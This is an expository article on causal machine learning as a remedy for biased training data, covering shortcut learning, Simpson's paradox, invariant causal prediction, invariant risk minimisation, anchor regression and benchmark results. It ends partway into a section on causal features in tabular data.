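# Learning causes instead of correlations as a defence against biased data

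## How does biased data mislead a system that learns correlations?

Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of having a person write its rules, so the program usually picks up any bias in the examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that predicted hiring decisions from résumés and favoured men. One proposed remedy is causal machine learning, which *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines as a family of methods that describe in equations the process that produced the data, so that a user can work out what would happen if part of that process changed. Many misleading patterns come from how people collected the data or from circumstances at the time, and a description of causes might separate those patterns from the ones that matter.

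### What ordinary training rewards

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, searches for the function f with the smallest average error on pairs of inputs x and correct answers y. That average is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss ℓ grows as the prediction departs from the answer. The formula doesn't account for why x and y go together, so the search gives weight to any feature of the input that lowers the average error. Kaddour and colleagues call this "a feature, not a bug", since a model that ignored a usable association would waste information.

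*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can keep its training error low by sorting green pictures from beige ones, but it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case, in which a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then make a reasonable guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate without much information about the lungs.

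The usual test does not reveal this problem, because developers randomly split one pool of data into a training part and a test part, and both contain the same accidental pattern. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. It did well on new pictures with that layout but did no better than random guessing once the positions changed. Collecting more data in the same way does not help much either, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the accidental pattern.

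One might expect the search to settle on the real feature whenever that feature is also in the data. Often it does not. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives two reasons: the accidental feature may be easier to learn, or it may be less noisy. Arjovsky and colleagues have a three-line example that makes the second reason exact:

- X₁ is random, with variance σ².
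- Y equals X₁ plus noise, also with variance σ².
- X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1.

X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is a consequence of Y. The best linear prediction of Y from both gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). For σ² = 10, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91, and the average squared error is 0.91, compared with 10 for a prediction from X₁ alone. Ordinary training therefore gives the consequence ten times the weight of the cause, which is right for forecasting while conditions stay the same. But if someone sets X₂ to a million by hand, the prediction rises by about 909,000 even though Y does not change.

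In a neural network, the effects of biased data can also carry over to other tasks. The network's earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the last layer computes the answer from that list. Developers often reuse a representation for other tasks. If it records how green a picture is but not the outline of the animal, clean labels for the next task will not restore the outline.

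### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

The three lines about X₁, Y and X₂ form a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable, describing how it arises from its direct causes and independent noise. The equations have a direction. Y appears in the equation for X₂ because Y produces X₂. Rearranging that equation to put Y on the left would misdescribe the process, even though the numbers would still fit.

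In a model of hospital patients, severity of illness (S) is determined by factors outside the model. Treatment (T) depends on severity, because doctors examine patients before deciding how to treat them. Recovery (R) depends on both. Severity is therefore a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even where neither causes the other. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict birth rates in European countries, possibly because economic development affects both.

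An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the hospital model, do(T = treated) replaces the equation for the doctors' decision with treatment for everyone and leaves the equations for severity and recovery unchanged. A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a single past case if one thing had been different.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this notation, arranges questions on three levels. The first level covers observation, such as the recovery rate among patients who happened to get the treatment, P(R | T = treated). The second covers intervention, such as the recovery rate if the hospital treated everybody, P(R | do(T = treated)). The third covers counterfactuals, such as whether a particular patient who went untreated and did not recover would have recovered with treatment. Data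 from a lower level do not in general settle a question on a higher one (this is a theorem), so the missing information has to come from assumptions or experiments.

### A helpful treatment that looks harmful

Suppose the hospital has 200 patients, half with mild cases and half with severe ones, and its doctors give the treatment mostly to the severe cases.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
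| Mild | 19 of 20 recover (95%) | 72 of 80 recover (90%) |
| Severe | 40 of 80 recover (50%) | 8 of 20 recover (40%) |
| All | 59 of 100 recover (59%) | 80 of 100 recover (80%) |

Treatment helps mild patients by 5 points and severe patients by 10, yet treated patients as a whole do 21 points worse than untreated ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A model given only the treatment column will learn that treatment goes with poor recovery. This correlation gives correct forecasts as long as doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way, but it would be badly wrong to stop treating people because of it.

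The raw figure for treated patients is an average over the two groups, weighted by how common each group is among the treated: 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.59. For the untreated it is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.80. The two averages use different weights, and the whole reversal comes from that. Adjustment replaces both sets of weights with the make-up of the full population:

P(R | do(T = t)) = Σₛ P(R | T = t, S = s) · P(S = s)

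With half the patients mild and half severe, this gives 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.725 under treatment and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.65 without it, an effect of +7.5 percentage points. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) explains that the swap is legitimate because treatment does not alter how severe a patient was beforehand, so the group sizes should stay the same when the treatment changes.

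That justification rests on knowledge from outside the table. Suppose the column recorded blood pressure after the treatment, and the drug itself pushed patients into the worse group, which in turn affected their recovery. With no other confounder at work, 59% against 80% would be the correct comparison, and the adjusted figure would hide real harm. The same twelve numbers support opposite advice, depending on whether the variable influences the treatment or the treatment influences the variable. Pearl (2013) argues in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox* that avoiding the paradoxical conclusion takes causal considerations, not statistical ones. *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) disputes part of this, arguing that probability theory alone can state when the reversal occurs and explain why it surprises people. That may well be so, but a doctor using the table to choose a treatment still needs to know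 the direction of causation.

Counterfactual questions also require knowing the equation that determines each patient's outcome. To find the chance that treatment would have saved a severe patient who went untreated and did not recover, we infer what the noise term must have been for this patient, change the treatment, and recompute the outcome. Suppose the noise is a frailty score spread evenly from 0 to 100, and severe patients recover if they score below 40 without treatment or below 50 with it. This patient's score must be between 40 and 100. Treatment would have saved those between 40 and 50, so the chance is 10 in 60, or one in six. A different equation, in which the drug saves patients who would otherwise not recover but harms those who would have recovered without it, can produce the same recovery rates of 40% and 50% and put the chance as high as five in six. Even a perfect randomised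 trial could not distinguish between the two equations, because it would measure only the two rates.

### Four kinds of biased input

The bias in the hospital table is confounding. A causal method can remove it in principle if the confounder is in the records and the directions of cause and effect are known. If nobody had recorded severity, data on more patients would not have helped. Kaddour and colleagues note that when the data and assumptions do not determine an effect, no amount of additional data will isolate it.

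Selective recording means that some kinds of cases are more likely to enter the dataset than others. Of the hospital's 20 severe, untreated patients, 8 recovered and 12 did not. If the hospital loses the files of half of those 12, the surviving files show 8 recoveries in 14, or 57%. The recovery rate for severe patients who were treated is 50%, so treatment now looks harmful even among severe patients, and adjusting for severity cannot correct the error. A causal method can still help, but only if it adds an equation for how cases come to be recorded and has some information about the missing ones.

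Spurious features predict the answer in the training data but not when conditions change. Confounding and selective recording both produce them, but they deserve a separate name because the harm is a bad prediction rather than a wrong estimate of an effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on waterbird pictures is an artefact of how the pictures were collected. An attacker can also plant such a cue, which security researchers call data poisoning. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task, since someone classifying habitats should use the water. A causal method could in principle discard the background if a person states that it does not make a bird a waterbird, or if the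 data include cases where bird type and background don't match.

False or slanted statements are a different problem, because the data are themselves claims. Suppose many people write online that the treatment kills patients. The dataset accurately records what they wrote. No patients are missing from it, and adding a column for severity would not correct the claim. Ordinary training rewards a language model for giving high probability to the next words of such text, whoever wrote them and for whatever reason. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues from this that such a model separates likely continuations from unlikely ones, not true statements from false ones. That is a fair description of the training objective, but what trained models end up representing is an empirical question. Looking for patterns that are stable across sources also offers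 little protection, because every website can repeat a falsehood as consistently as a fact.

A system can still try to reason causally from a statement to the facts behind it, because the statement has causes, including those facts and the speaker's motives. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing most text as communication acts, which are records that someone claimed x, with the source and date. Whether x is true becomes a latent variable, which the data do not record and the system has to estimate. The paper sets out requirements for this conversion but gives no finished algorithm. The reverse practice, training on confident text about things that do not exist, may disturb a model's separation of real from fictional entities. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures this side effect,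 although on well-known fiction the separation stayed close to the original model's.

### Why causal relations might outlast the bias

The central hypothesis of this research is that causal relations tend to survive changes that break other correlations, so a representation built on them should carry over less of the bias. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, so their joint statistics of altitude and temperature differ. But altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both countries, so the temperature to expect at a given altitude should be nearly the same. The altitude to expect at a given temperature can differ between them, because it depends on where each country has its stations.

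They derive this from a principle of independent mechanisms, under which the process that produces each variable from its causes neither influences the other processes nor carries information about them. If the principle holds, a small change in circumstances should usually disturb only a few of the equations. In the hospital case, a second hospital might have the same drug and the same kinds of patients, but doctors who treat mostly mild cases. Of its 100 treated patients, 80 are mild, and of its 100 untreated patients, 80 are severe. Only the equation for the doctors' decision differs from the first hospital. Raw recovery at the second hospital is 86% with treatment and 50% without, a gap of +36 points compared with −21 at the first. The adjusted effect is +7.5 points at both hospitals.

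*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that any algorithm with guaranteed performance in unseen settings must encode causal structure, at least implicitly. The proof is a brief sketch, and it assumes much of what it is meant to prove by defining every stable feature as causal. A consequence of the outcome can also be stable. For example, X₂ predicts Y reliably until somebody alters the noise or tampers with X₂. Kaddour and colleagues more carefully present the available methods as ways to exploit partial stability, and they warn that assumptions such as the absence of hidden confounders may be impossible to verify from data.

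Causal relations can also be unjust. If recruiters marked women down, then sex was a cause of the recorded decisions, and an accurate causal model of them will contain an arrow from sex to the decision. The model makes this effect visible and lets someone compute decisions without it, but a person has to choose to remove it.

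## Can causes be found by looking for what stays constant across settings?

If causal relations survive changes that break other correlations, one can look for causes by gathering data from several environments, such as hospitals, countries or years, and looking for the relations that hold in all of them. This does not require knowing the causal equations beforehand or running an experiment. It uses labels that record which environment each example came from. Developers usually discard those labels, and Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the routine shuffling of training and test data destroys the evidence about which correlations are stable.

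### Testing every set of variables

The idea became an algorithm, invariant causal prediction, in the work of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. It relies on a property of structural causal models. Suppose outside interference changes some variables but leaves the equation for the target Y alone. Then the distribution of Y, given all of its direct causes, stays the same. If we leave out one of the causes, or use a consequence of Y as a predictor, the distribution will often change. In the linear version, the algorithm has three steps:

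1. For each subset S of the recorded variables, including the empty set, fit a linear regression of Y on S.
2. Test whether the weights are the same in every environment, and whether the residuals (the part of Y that the regression leaves unexplained) have the same distribution. Reject S if the differences are larger than chance would explain at a chosen error level α, such as 5%.
3. Return the variables that belong to every set that passed.

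We can try this on the three variables from the previous section, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Suppose the noise in Y and in X₂ has variance 1 in every environment, while X₁ has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. With unlimited data, the regressions give the following results.

| Set | Weights, first environment | Weights, second environment | Residual variance | Result |
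|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 2 and 5 | fails |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | passes |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | fails |
| X₁, X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | passes |

The pair passes even though X₂ is not a cause, because Y affects X₂ in the same way in both environments. X₁ is the only variable in both passing sets, so the algorithm correctly returns X₁.

Taking the intersection also guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every variable the algorithm returns is a true direct cause. The true set of causes, S\*, is stable, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If S\* passes, it is one of the intersected sets, so the intersection contains only variables in S\*. The guarantee holds however many subsets are tested, because a false cause can be returned only if the test rejects S\*.

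This guarantee covers false inclusions only, so an empty answer never violates it. The algorithm returns nothing when there is just one environment, because the empty set then passes trivially. It also returns nothing when two passing sets have no variable in common, which can happen if two variables are near-copies of each other and either one predicts Y in a stable way. If something interferes with Y itself, every set may fail, leaving no stable relation to report. Peters and colleagues regard this caution as the method's main advantage. In their simulations on 100 kinds of linear model, the method included a false cause in at most about 5% of runs, while the rate for every competing method reached 40% or more in some settings. But it was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

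Adding environments may enlarge the set of causes that can be identified from the data and never shrinks it, as long as the equation for Y is the same in all of them. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the algorithm can recover all the direct causes if there is one undisturbed environment and, for each variable other than Y, another environment that fixes that variable alone at a value other than its usual average. This condition is demanding, but in some models a single intervention on the right variable is enough, even if the analyst doesn't know which variable it was.

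An analyst with only one dataset can try to create environments by splitting it. The split has to use a variable that Y does not influence, such as one whose value was set before Y occurred. Splitting on a consequence of Y can destroy the stable relation, because it selects cases according to their outcome.

The basic version also assumes that no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. A weaker test can relax this assumption if the environment does not influence the hidden variable, but it takes much more computation. The number of subsets to test also doubles with each added variable. For a yeast dataset with 6,170 genes, Peters and colleagues first reduced the candidates to ten per target gene and then tested sets of at most three. An image has far more than 6,170 pixels, and no single pixel causes anything we would want to predict.

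### Learning an invariant representation

Invariant risk minimisation is the attempt by Arjovsky and colleagues to carry the idea over to such inputs. Their example uses the same three variables, but now the noise in Y changes along with X₁. Write s for the variance of X₁ and also for the variance of the noise in Y, and keep the noise in X₂ at 1. The weights of the best linear prediction of Y are then:

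| Variables used | Formula | s = 1 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | s/(s + ½) | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/(s + 1) and s/(s + 1) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.80 |

In the regression on X₂ alone, the weight is the covariance of X₂ with Y, 2s, divided by the variance of X₂, 2s + 1. As s grows, the fixed noise in X₂ matters relatively less, so X₂ follows Y more closely and gets more weight. The regression on X₁ is the only one in the table whose weight is the same in every environment. Invariant causal prediction would still reject X₁ because the residual variance is s, which differs between environments. It would reject the other sets too and return no causes. Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the expected value of Y given the features match across environments, and they allow the spread around it to vary.

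They write the predictor as a representation Φ followed by a last layer w. With Rₑ for the average error in environment e, the objective is:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: in every environment e, no other last layer on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

The objective has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Without the constraints, the sum would be ordinary training with each environment weighted equally. The constraints exclude any representation that would need different last layers in different environments. For example, they exclude X₂ alone, because its best weight is 0.67 in one environment and 0.89 in the other. A representation that always outputs zero satisfies the constraints, because every linear last layer then outputs zero and is equally good in every environment. The error term is therefore needed to select X₁ over the zero representation.

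Solving a separate minimisation for each environment at every training step is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty. They base it on the derivative of the error with respect to w, which for the usual losses is zero exactly when w is optimal. Penalising the distance between w and the best last layer for each environment fails in their own example, where Φ outputs X₁ and c·X₂, and w ignores the second feature. As c shrinks towards its correct value of zero, the best weight on c·X₂ grows without limit to compensate, and so does the distance, whereas the derivative changes smoothly with c.

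There is one more loophole. Dividing Φ by a large number and multiplying w by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the penalty almost vanish. To close it, they fix w at the number 1 and let Φ output the prediction itself. The practical objective, known as IRMv1, is then:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (derivative of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

The first term is the prediction error. The second is large if multiplying all predictions in an environment by the same factor would improve them. The number λ sets how much accuracy to give up for stability, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

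For the prediction 0.8·X₂ in the example, the derivative of the squared error is 0.64 when s = 1 and −1.28 when s = 4, so the predictions should be smaller in the first environment and larger in the second. The penalty is 0.64² + 1.28², or about 2.05, compared with zero for the prediction X₁. But the total squared error over the two environments is only 1.68 for 0.8·X₂, compared with 5 for X₁, so X₁ has the lower overall score only if λ exceeds about 1.6.

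We can also check every other linear prediction aX₁ + bX₂. Its derivative is zero when

s·(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

The left side is a straight line in s, so it can be zero at two different values of s only if both coefficients are zero. That requires b = 0 and either a = 0 or a = 1. Of these two values of a, a = 1 gives the lower error. Two environments are therefore enough here, and the answer remains right for values of s absent from training.

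### How many environments are enough?

Real data have many spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that their approach works in linear problems if there are enough sufficiently different environments, but the number required grows with the number of inputs, and they did not prove a similar result for nonlinear problems. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed what happens when there are too few environments.

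In the model, each example has a label of +1 or −1. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while another dₑ features relate to it differently in different environments. The model assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective, not sampling error. In the linear case, the objective's best solution ignores the varying features if and only if there are more than dₑ environments.

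A combination of background features can satisfy the constraint even when no single feature does. Suppose two measurements describe the background in pictures of cows and camels, one for greenness and one for fences, each with noise of variance 1. In the first country, greenness averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels, and the fence score averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels. In the second country, these averages are swapped between the two measurements. Neither measurement has a stable relation to the animal, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries, with the same noise. The best last layer for the sum is therefore the same in both countries, so the sum satisfies the constraint although it contains only background information. A third country where greenness averages 3 for cows and the fence score averages −3 would rule out the sum, which would average 0 for cows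 there. But with a third background measurement, some combination would again be stable across all three countries. Finding such a combination means solving one equation per environment with one unknown per varying feature, which is usually possible until the equations outnumber the unknowns. Photograph backgrounds may well vary in thousands of ways, and few datasets come from thousands of distinct environments.

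A classifier can rely heavily on such a combination. Suppose the animal's shape score averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, also with variance 1. A classifier that uses only shape then misclassifies about 16% of the training pictures, while one that uses only the sum of the two background scores misclassifies about 0.2%. Both satisfy the constraint, so minimising the error favours the background. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that, with too few environments, a predictor made entirely of varying features can satisfy the constraint and beat the best invariant predictor on the training environments where its combined signal is strong enough.

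For nonlinear representations, having enough training environments no longer guarantees that the method finds the stable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that outputs only the stable features when the input resembles one of the training environments, and all the features otherwise. Almost all training examples fall into the first case, so the penalty is tiny (it shrinks exponentially as the number of varying features grows), and distinguishing this predictor from the intended one would take exponentially many samples. In a new environment far enough from all the training environments, almost every input falls into the second case, and the predictor behaves like one produced by ordinary training. If the correlation with the varying features has also reversed strongly enough, it gets more than about 97% of its answers wrong. Several later objectives fail on the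 same constructions, including one that penalises differences in error between environments.

This theorem shows that a bad solution with a nearly perfect score exists, but not that training will find it. To reach that solution, a network would have to learn a rather odd switch between two modes. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that the construction also depends on training environments that hardly overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them. These are fair objections to treating the theorem as a prediction of what training will produce. But it does mean that a low penalty in training doesn't guarantee good performance in distant environments, which are the ones the method was meant for. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments cover nearly everything that could occur, ordinary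 training should do about as well as the method.

### The gap between the constraint and the penalty

Kamath and colleagues found a failure in a much simpler setting, with two input bits and enough environments. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The bit X₁ agrees with Y 90% of the time in every environment. The bit X₂ agrees with Y 80% of the time in the first training environment, 75% in the second, and only 10% in the test environment. They compared ordinary training, the original constraint (which allows any function as a last layer), and the scaling condition behind IRMv1, enforced exactly. The table gives the size of each prediction and the loss, which is half the squared error. Every prediction has the same sign as X₁.

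| Method | Prediction if X₁ and X₂ agree | Prediction if they disagree | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Original constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Scaling condition | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The original constraint produces a predictor that correctly ignores X₂. The scaling condition produces one that depends on X₂ even more than an ordinarily trained predictor does, and that has a higher loss on the test environment.

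This happens because a single scaling factor is a weak check. When both bits are +1, the true average of Y is 0.95 in the first training environment and 0.93 in the second, so a prediction of 0.96 is slightly too high in both. When X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1, the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so a prediction of 0.29 is too low in both. Multiplying all predictions by a common factor moves them up or down together, which would improve one kind of case and worsen the other. At these values the two effects cancel exactly. If the last layer could be any function, it would correct each case separately, and differently in each environment, so the original constraint excludes this predictor.

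Adding more environments of the same type doesn't rule out predictors that use X₂. The scaling condition is again linear, this time in the probability that X₂ disagrees with Y, so a predictor that satisfies it at two values of that probability satisfies it at all of them. The same kind of algebra eliminated X₂ in the linear example, but here it leaves predictors that use X₂ among the candidates. The error term then selects the candidate with the lowest error, which is the right one only if the average probability of disagreement across the training environments is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

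Even the original constraint can select the wrong predictor. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each have a perfectly stable relation to Y, but one of them gives no information when it is zero. How often it is zero varies between environments, so its usefulness varies too. Both predictors are invariant, and the method selects the one with the lower training loss. If the uninformative zeros are rare in the training environments, the method selects the feature that has them, although the other feature performs better in the worst case.

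In practice, sampling error makes measured frequencies differ slightly between environments even where the true ones are equal, so probably no useful predictor is exactly stable in finite data. Kamath and colleagues took three environments where the method works and changed the probabilities by at most 0.005. The only predictor that then met the exact scaling condition was the one that always predicts zero. A moderate λ tolerates such differences, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

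### When every environment shares the bias

All of these methods learn from differences between environments, so they cannot detect a bias that never varies. In the extreme case, the environments are identical, for instance because someone split one dataset at random. Peters and colleagues observe that with Gaussian data every subset of variables then looks stable. Invariant causal prediction therefore identifies no causes. In invariant risk minimisation, the penalty has no effect, so the method finds the same solution as ordinary training.

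Environments can also differ a good deal without ruling out a predictor that uses a variable that isn't a cause. In the first table of this section, only the variance of X₁ changed, and the pair X₁ and X₂ had weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in both environments. That pair satisfies the invariance constraint and has an error of 0.5, compared with 1 for X₁ alone. Invariant risk minimisation looks for the most accurate predictor that satisfies the constraint, so it will select the pair, as ordinary training would. The prediction will then go wrong, as before, if somebody sets X₂ by hand. Invariant causal prediction avoids this mistake because it takes the intersection of all the sets of variables that pass.

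Taking the intersection does not help when the target itself is biased. Suppose recruiters at every firm score applicants by merit and then deduct five points from women. The firms differ in how many women apply and in how merit varies among applicants. Regressing the score on merit and sex gives weights of 1 and −5 at every firm, and invariant causal prediction will correctly return both variables as causes of the recorded score. A system that learns this relation will keep deducting five points from women, and because the relation is stable across firms, the deduction may even look like a fact about the applicants.

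If one firm hid applicants' sex from its recruiters, the weight on sex would be zero at that firm but not at the others, and every set of variables would fail the test. The analyst would learn that the firms score people differently, but not which firm to trust. That decision requires outside information, such as how the applicants later performed, or a judgement about what the score ought to measure. The test can also fail without any bias, as when a drug's causal effect is larger in one country than in another.

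### Anchor regression as a compromise

A predictor restricted to stable relations gives up accuracy in ordinary conditions in order to be safe under extreme changes, and extreme changes may never come. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a method for linear problems that lets the user choose a point in between. It needs an anchor, which is a recorded variable that causes differences in the data but that none of the other variables influence, such as the hospital, the year or the laboratory batch. The method splits the prediction error into the part that the anchor can explain linearly and the remainder, and it chooses the weights b that minimise

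average of (remainder)² + γ · average of (part explained by the anchor)².

If the errors are systematically positive in one hospital and negative in another, the explained part is large. Setting γ = 1 counts both parts equally, which is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts a heavier penalty on errors that vary with the anchor. As γ goes to infinity, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, an older technique that uses only the variation in X that comes from the anchor. This older technique recovers the causal weight if the anchor affects Y only through X and is unrelated to the confounder.

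Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with an anchor A that is +1 or −1 and a hidden confounder H:

- X equals A plus H plus noise.
- Y equals X plus 2H plus noise.

H and both noise terms have variance 1, and the causal weight of X is 1. Ordinary least squares gives 1.67 because X also carries information about H, which helps predict Y. In this example, the anchor regression weight is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), so γ = 5 gives 1.29. The next table shows the average squared error when an outside force replaces the anchor's contribution to X with a fixed shift.

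| Method | Weight | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Causal weight (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal weight has the same error at every shift, but that error is the largest of the three until the shift is fairly large. Anchor regression with γ = 5 has the smallest error at a shift of 1.8, and its error is still tolerable at a shift of 5.

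Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear structural causal model, the quantity anchor regression minimises equals the worst average squared error over all shifts up to a certain size in the directions the anchor moved the data during training. This size limit grows with the square root of γ. In the example, γ = 5 minimises the worst-case error for all shifts of X up to √5, or about 2.24. Choosing γ therefore means guessing how much larger future shifts will be than those in the training data.

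The theorem still holds when the anchor influences Y or the hidden confounder directly. The method can then no longer recover the causal weight, but it also protects against shifts in those variables, whereas the causal weight is a safe choice only against changes in X. In a second example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden confounder instead, and the causal weight has a larger error than least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift. However large γ is, the method does not protect against shifts in directions in which the anchor did not move the data. If the anchor is the firm and every firm deducts the same five points from women, a model that reproduces the deduction makes no errors that vary by firm, so raising γ does not remove the deduction.

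## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training in tests?

Invariance methods have beaten ordinary training by wide margins in tests where researchers planted a spurious feature and then reversed its correlation with the label. On data with natural differences between places, groups or picture styles, they have mostly tied with ordinary training or lost to it.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known success for an invariance method came in 2019 on Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a model that recognised every digit would score 75%. They then coloured each picture red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of pictures in the first training environment and 90% in the second, but only 10% in the test environment.

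On the pooled training data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape only 75%, so a model trained in the ordinary way can make fewer errors by following colour when the two disagree.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
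| Best possible invariant predictor (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

Compared with ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation was about 17 points less accurate on the training data and about 50 points more accurate on the test data. Ordinary training on grey pictures did somewhat better than invariant risk minimisation, so removing colour would have worked better for anyone who already knew it was the problem. Invariant risk minimisation is meant for people who don't know which feature is spurious.

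The test also suited the method unusually well. It had one planted shortcut, whose strength differed between the two training environments, and the relation between shape and label was the same in every environment.

### DomainBed and the choice of validation data

A year later, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published a much broader comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). It introduced DomainBed, a software testbed with seven image datasets, each divided into several environments. One dataset was Colored MNIST, and others included photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight special methods, including invariant risk minimisation, by training on all but one environment and testing on the one left out. Every method used the same network architectures and the same number of random trials to find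 good settings. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also outperformed the best previously published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They suspect that a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation were responsible. Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of each picture, for instance with shifted colours, which can make a spurious colour cue less reliable without any causal method.

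Earlier papers often gave ordinary training a weaker network or less tuning, and some did not compare against it at all. Kaddour and colleagues found that several papers on invariance claimed better performance under changed conditions without testing against the usual non-causal methods for handling such changes.

The results also depended on how developers chose settings such as the penalty weight λ. They normally train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on validation data set aside for this purpose. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three sources of validation data.

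| Source of validation data | Ordinary training, all datasets | Invariant risk minimisation, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | Invariant risk minimisation, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A share of each training environment | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

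The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three choices of test environment, so they are not comparable with the 2019 figures. But within the table, invariant risk minimisation has almost no advantage on this dataset unless the developer can use labelled data from the test environment.

This result is expected from the way the dataset was built. Suppose a developer trains one model that follows colour and another that follows shape. On validation data from the two training environments, the first scores 85% and the second 75%, so the developer keeps the first, which then scores 10% in the test environment. The same procedure will tend to select a small λ, because a large λ lowers accuracy on the validation data. Validating on each training environment in turn does not help either, because colour agrees with the label in both, and a model trained on only one has no second environment to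 compare it with. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also attributes much of the poor performance that DomainBed measured to spurious correlations in the validation data.

Developers can choose a method's settings using validation data from the test environment, but if they have such data, they could also train on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, though they report the results, with each method limited to 20 evaluations on the test environment. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

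Even with that help, the small overall lead of invariant risk minimisation comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it averages about 69.0%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary training. In those six, the environment changes what the pictures look like but probably not which label is correct for a given picture. They are therefore a weak test of how the method handles a shortcut that reverses, the problem it was designed for. The results do show that invariant risk minimisation is a poor default when nobody knows what kind of change to expect.

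### Causal features in real tables

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the underlying idea more directly by asking whether a model that uses only causes of the target holds up better in a new environment. They used 16 prediction tasks on subjects such as health, income and voting. The data were in tables with named columns, so a person could judge which columns were causes.

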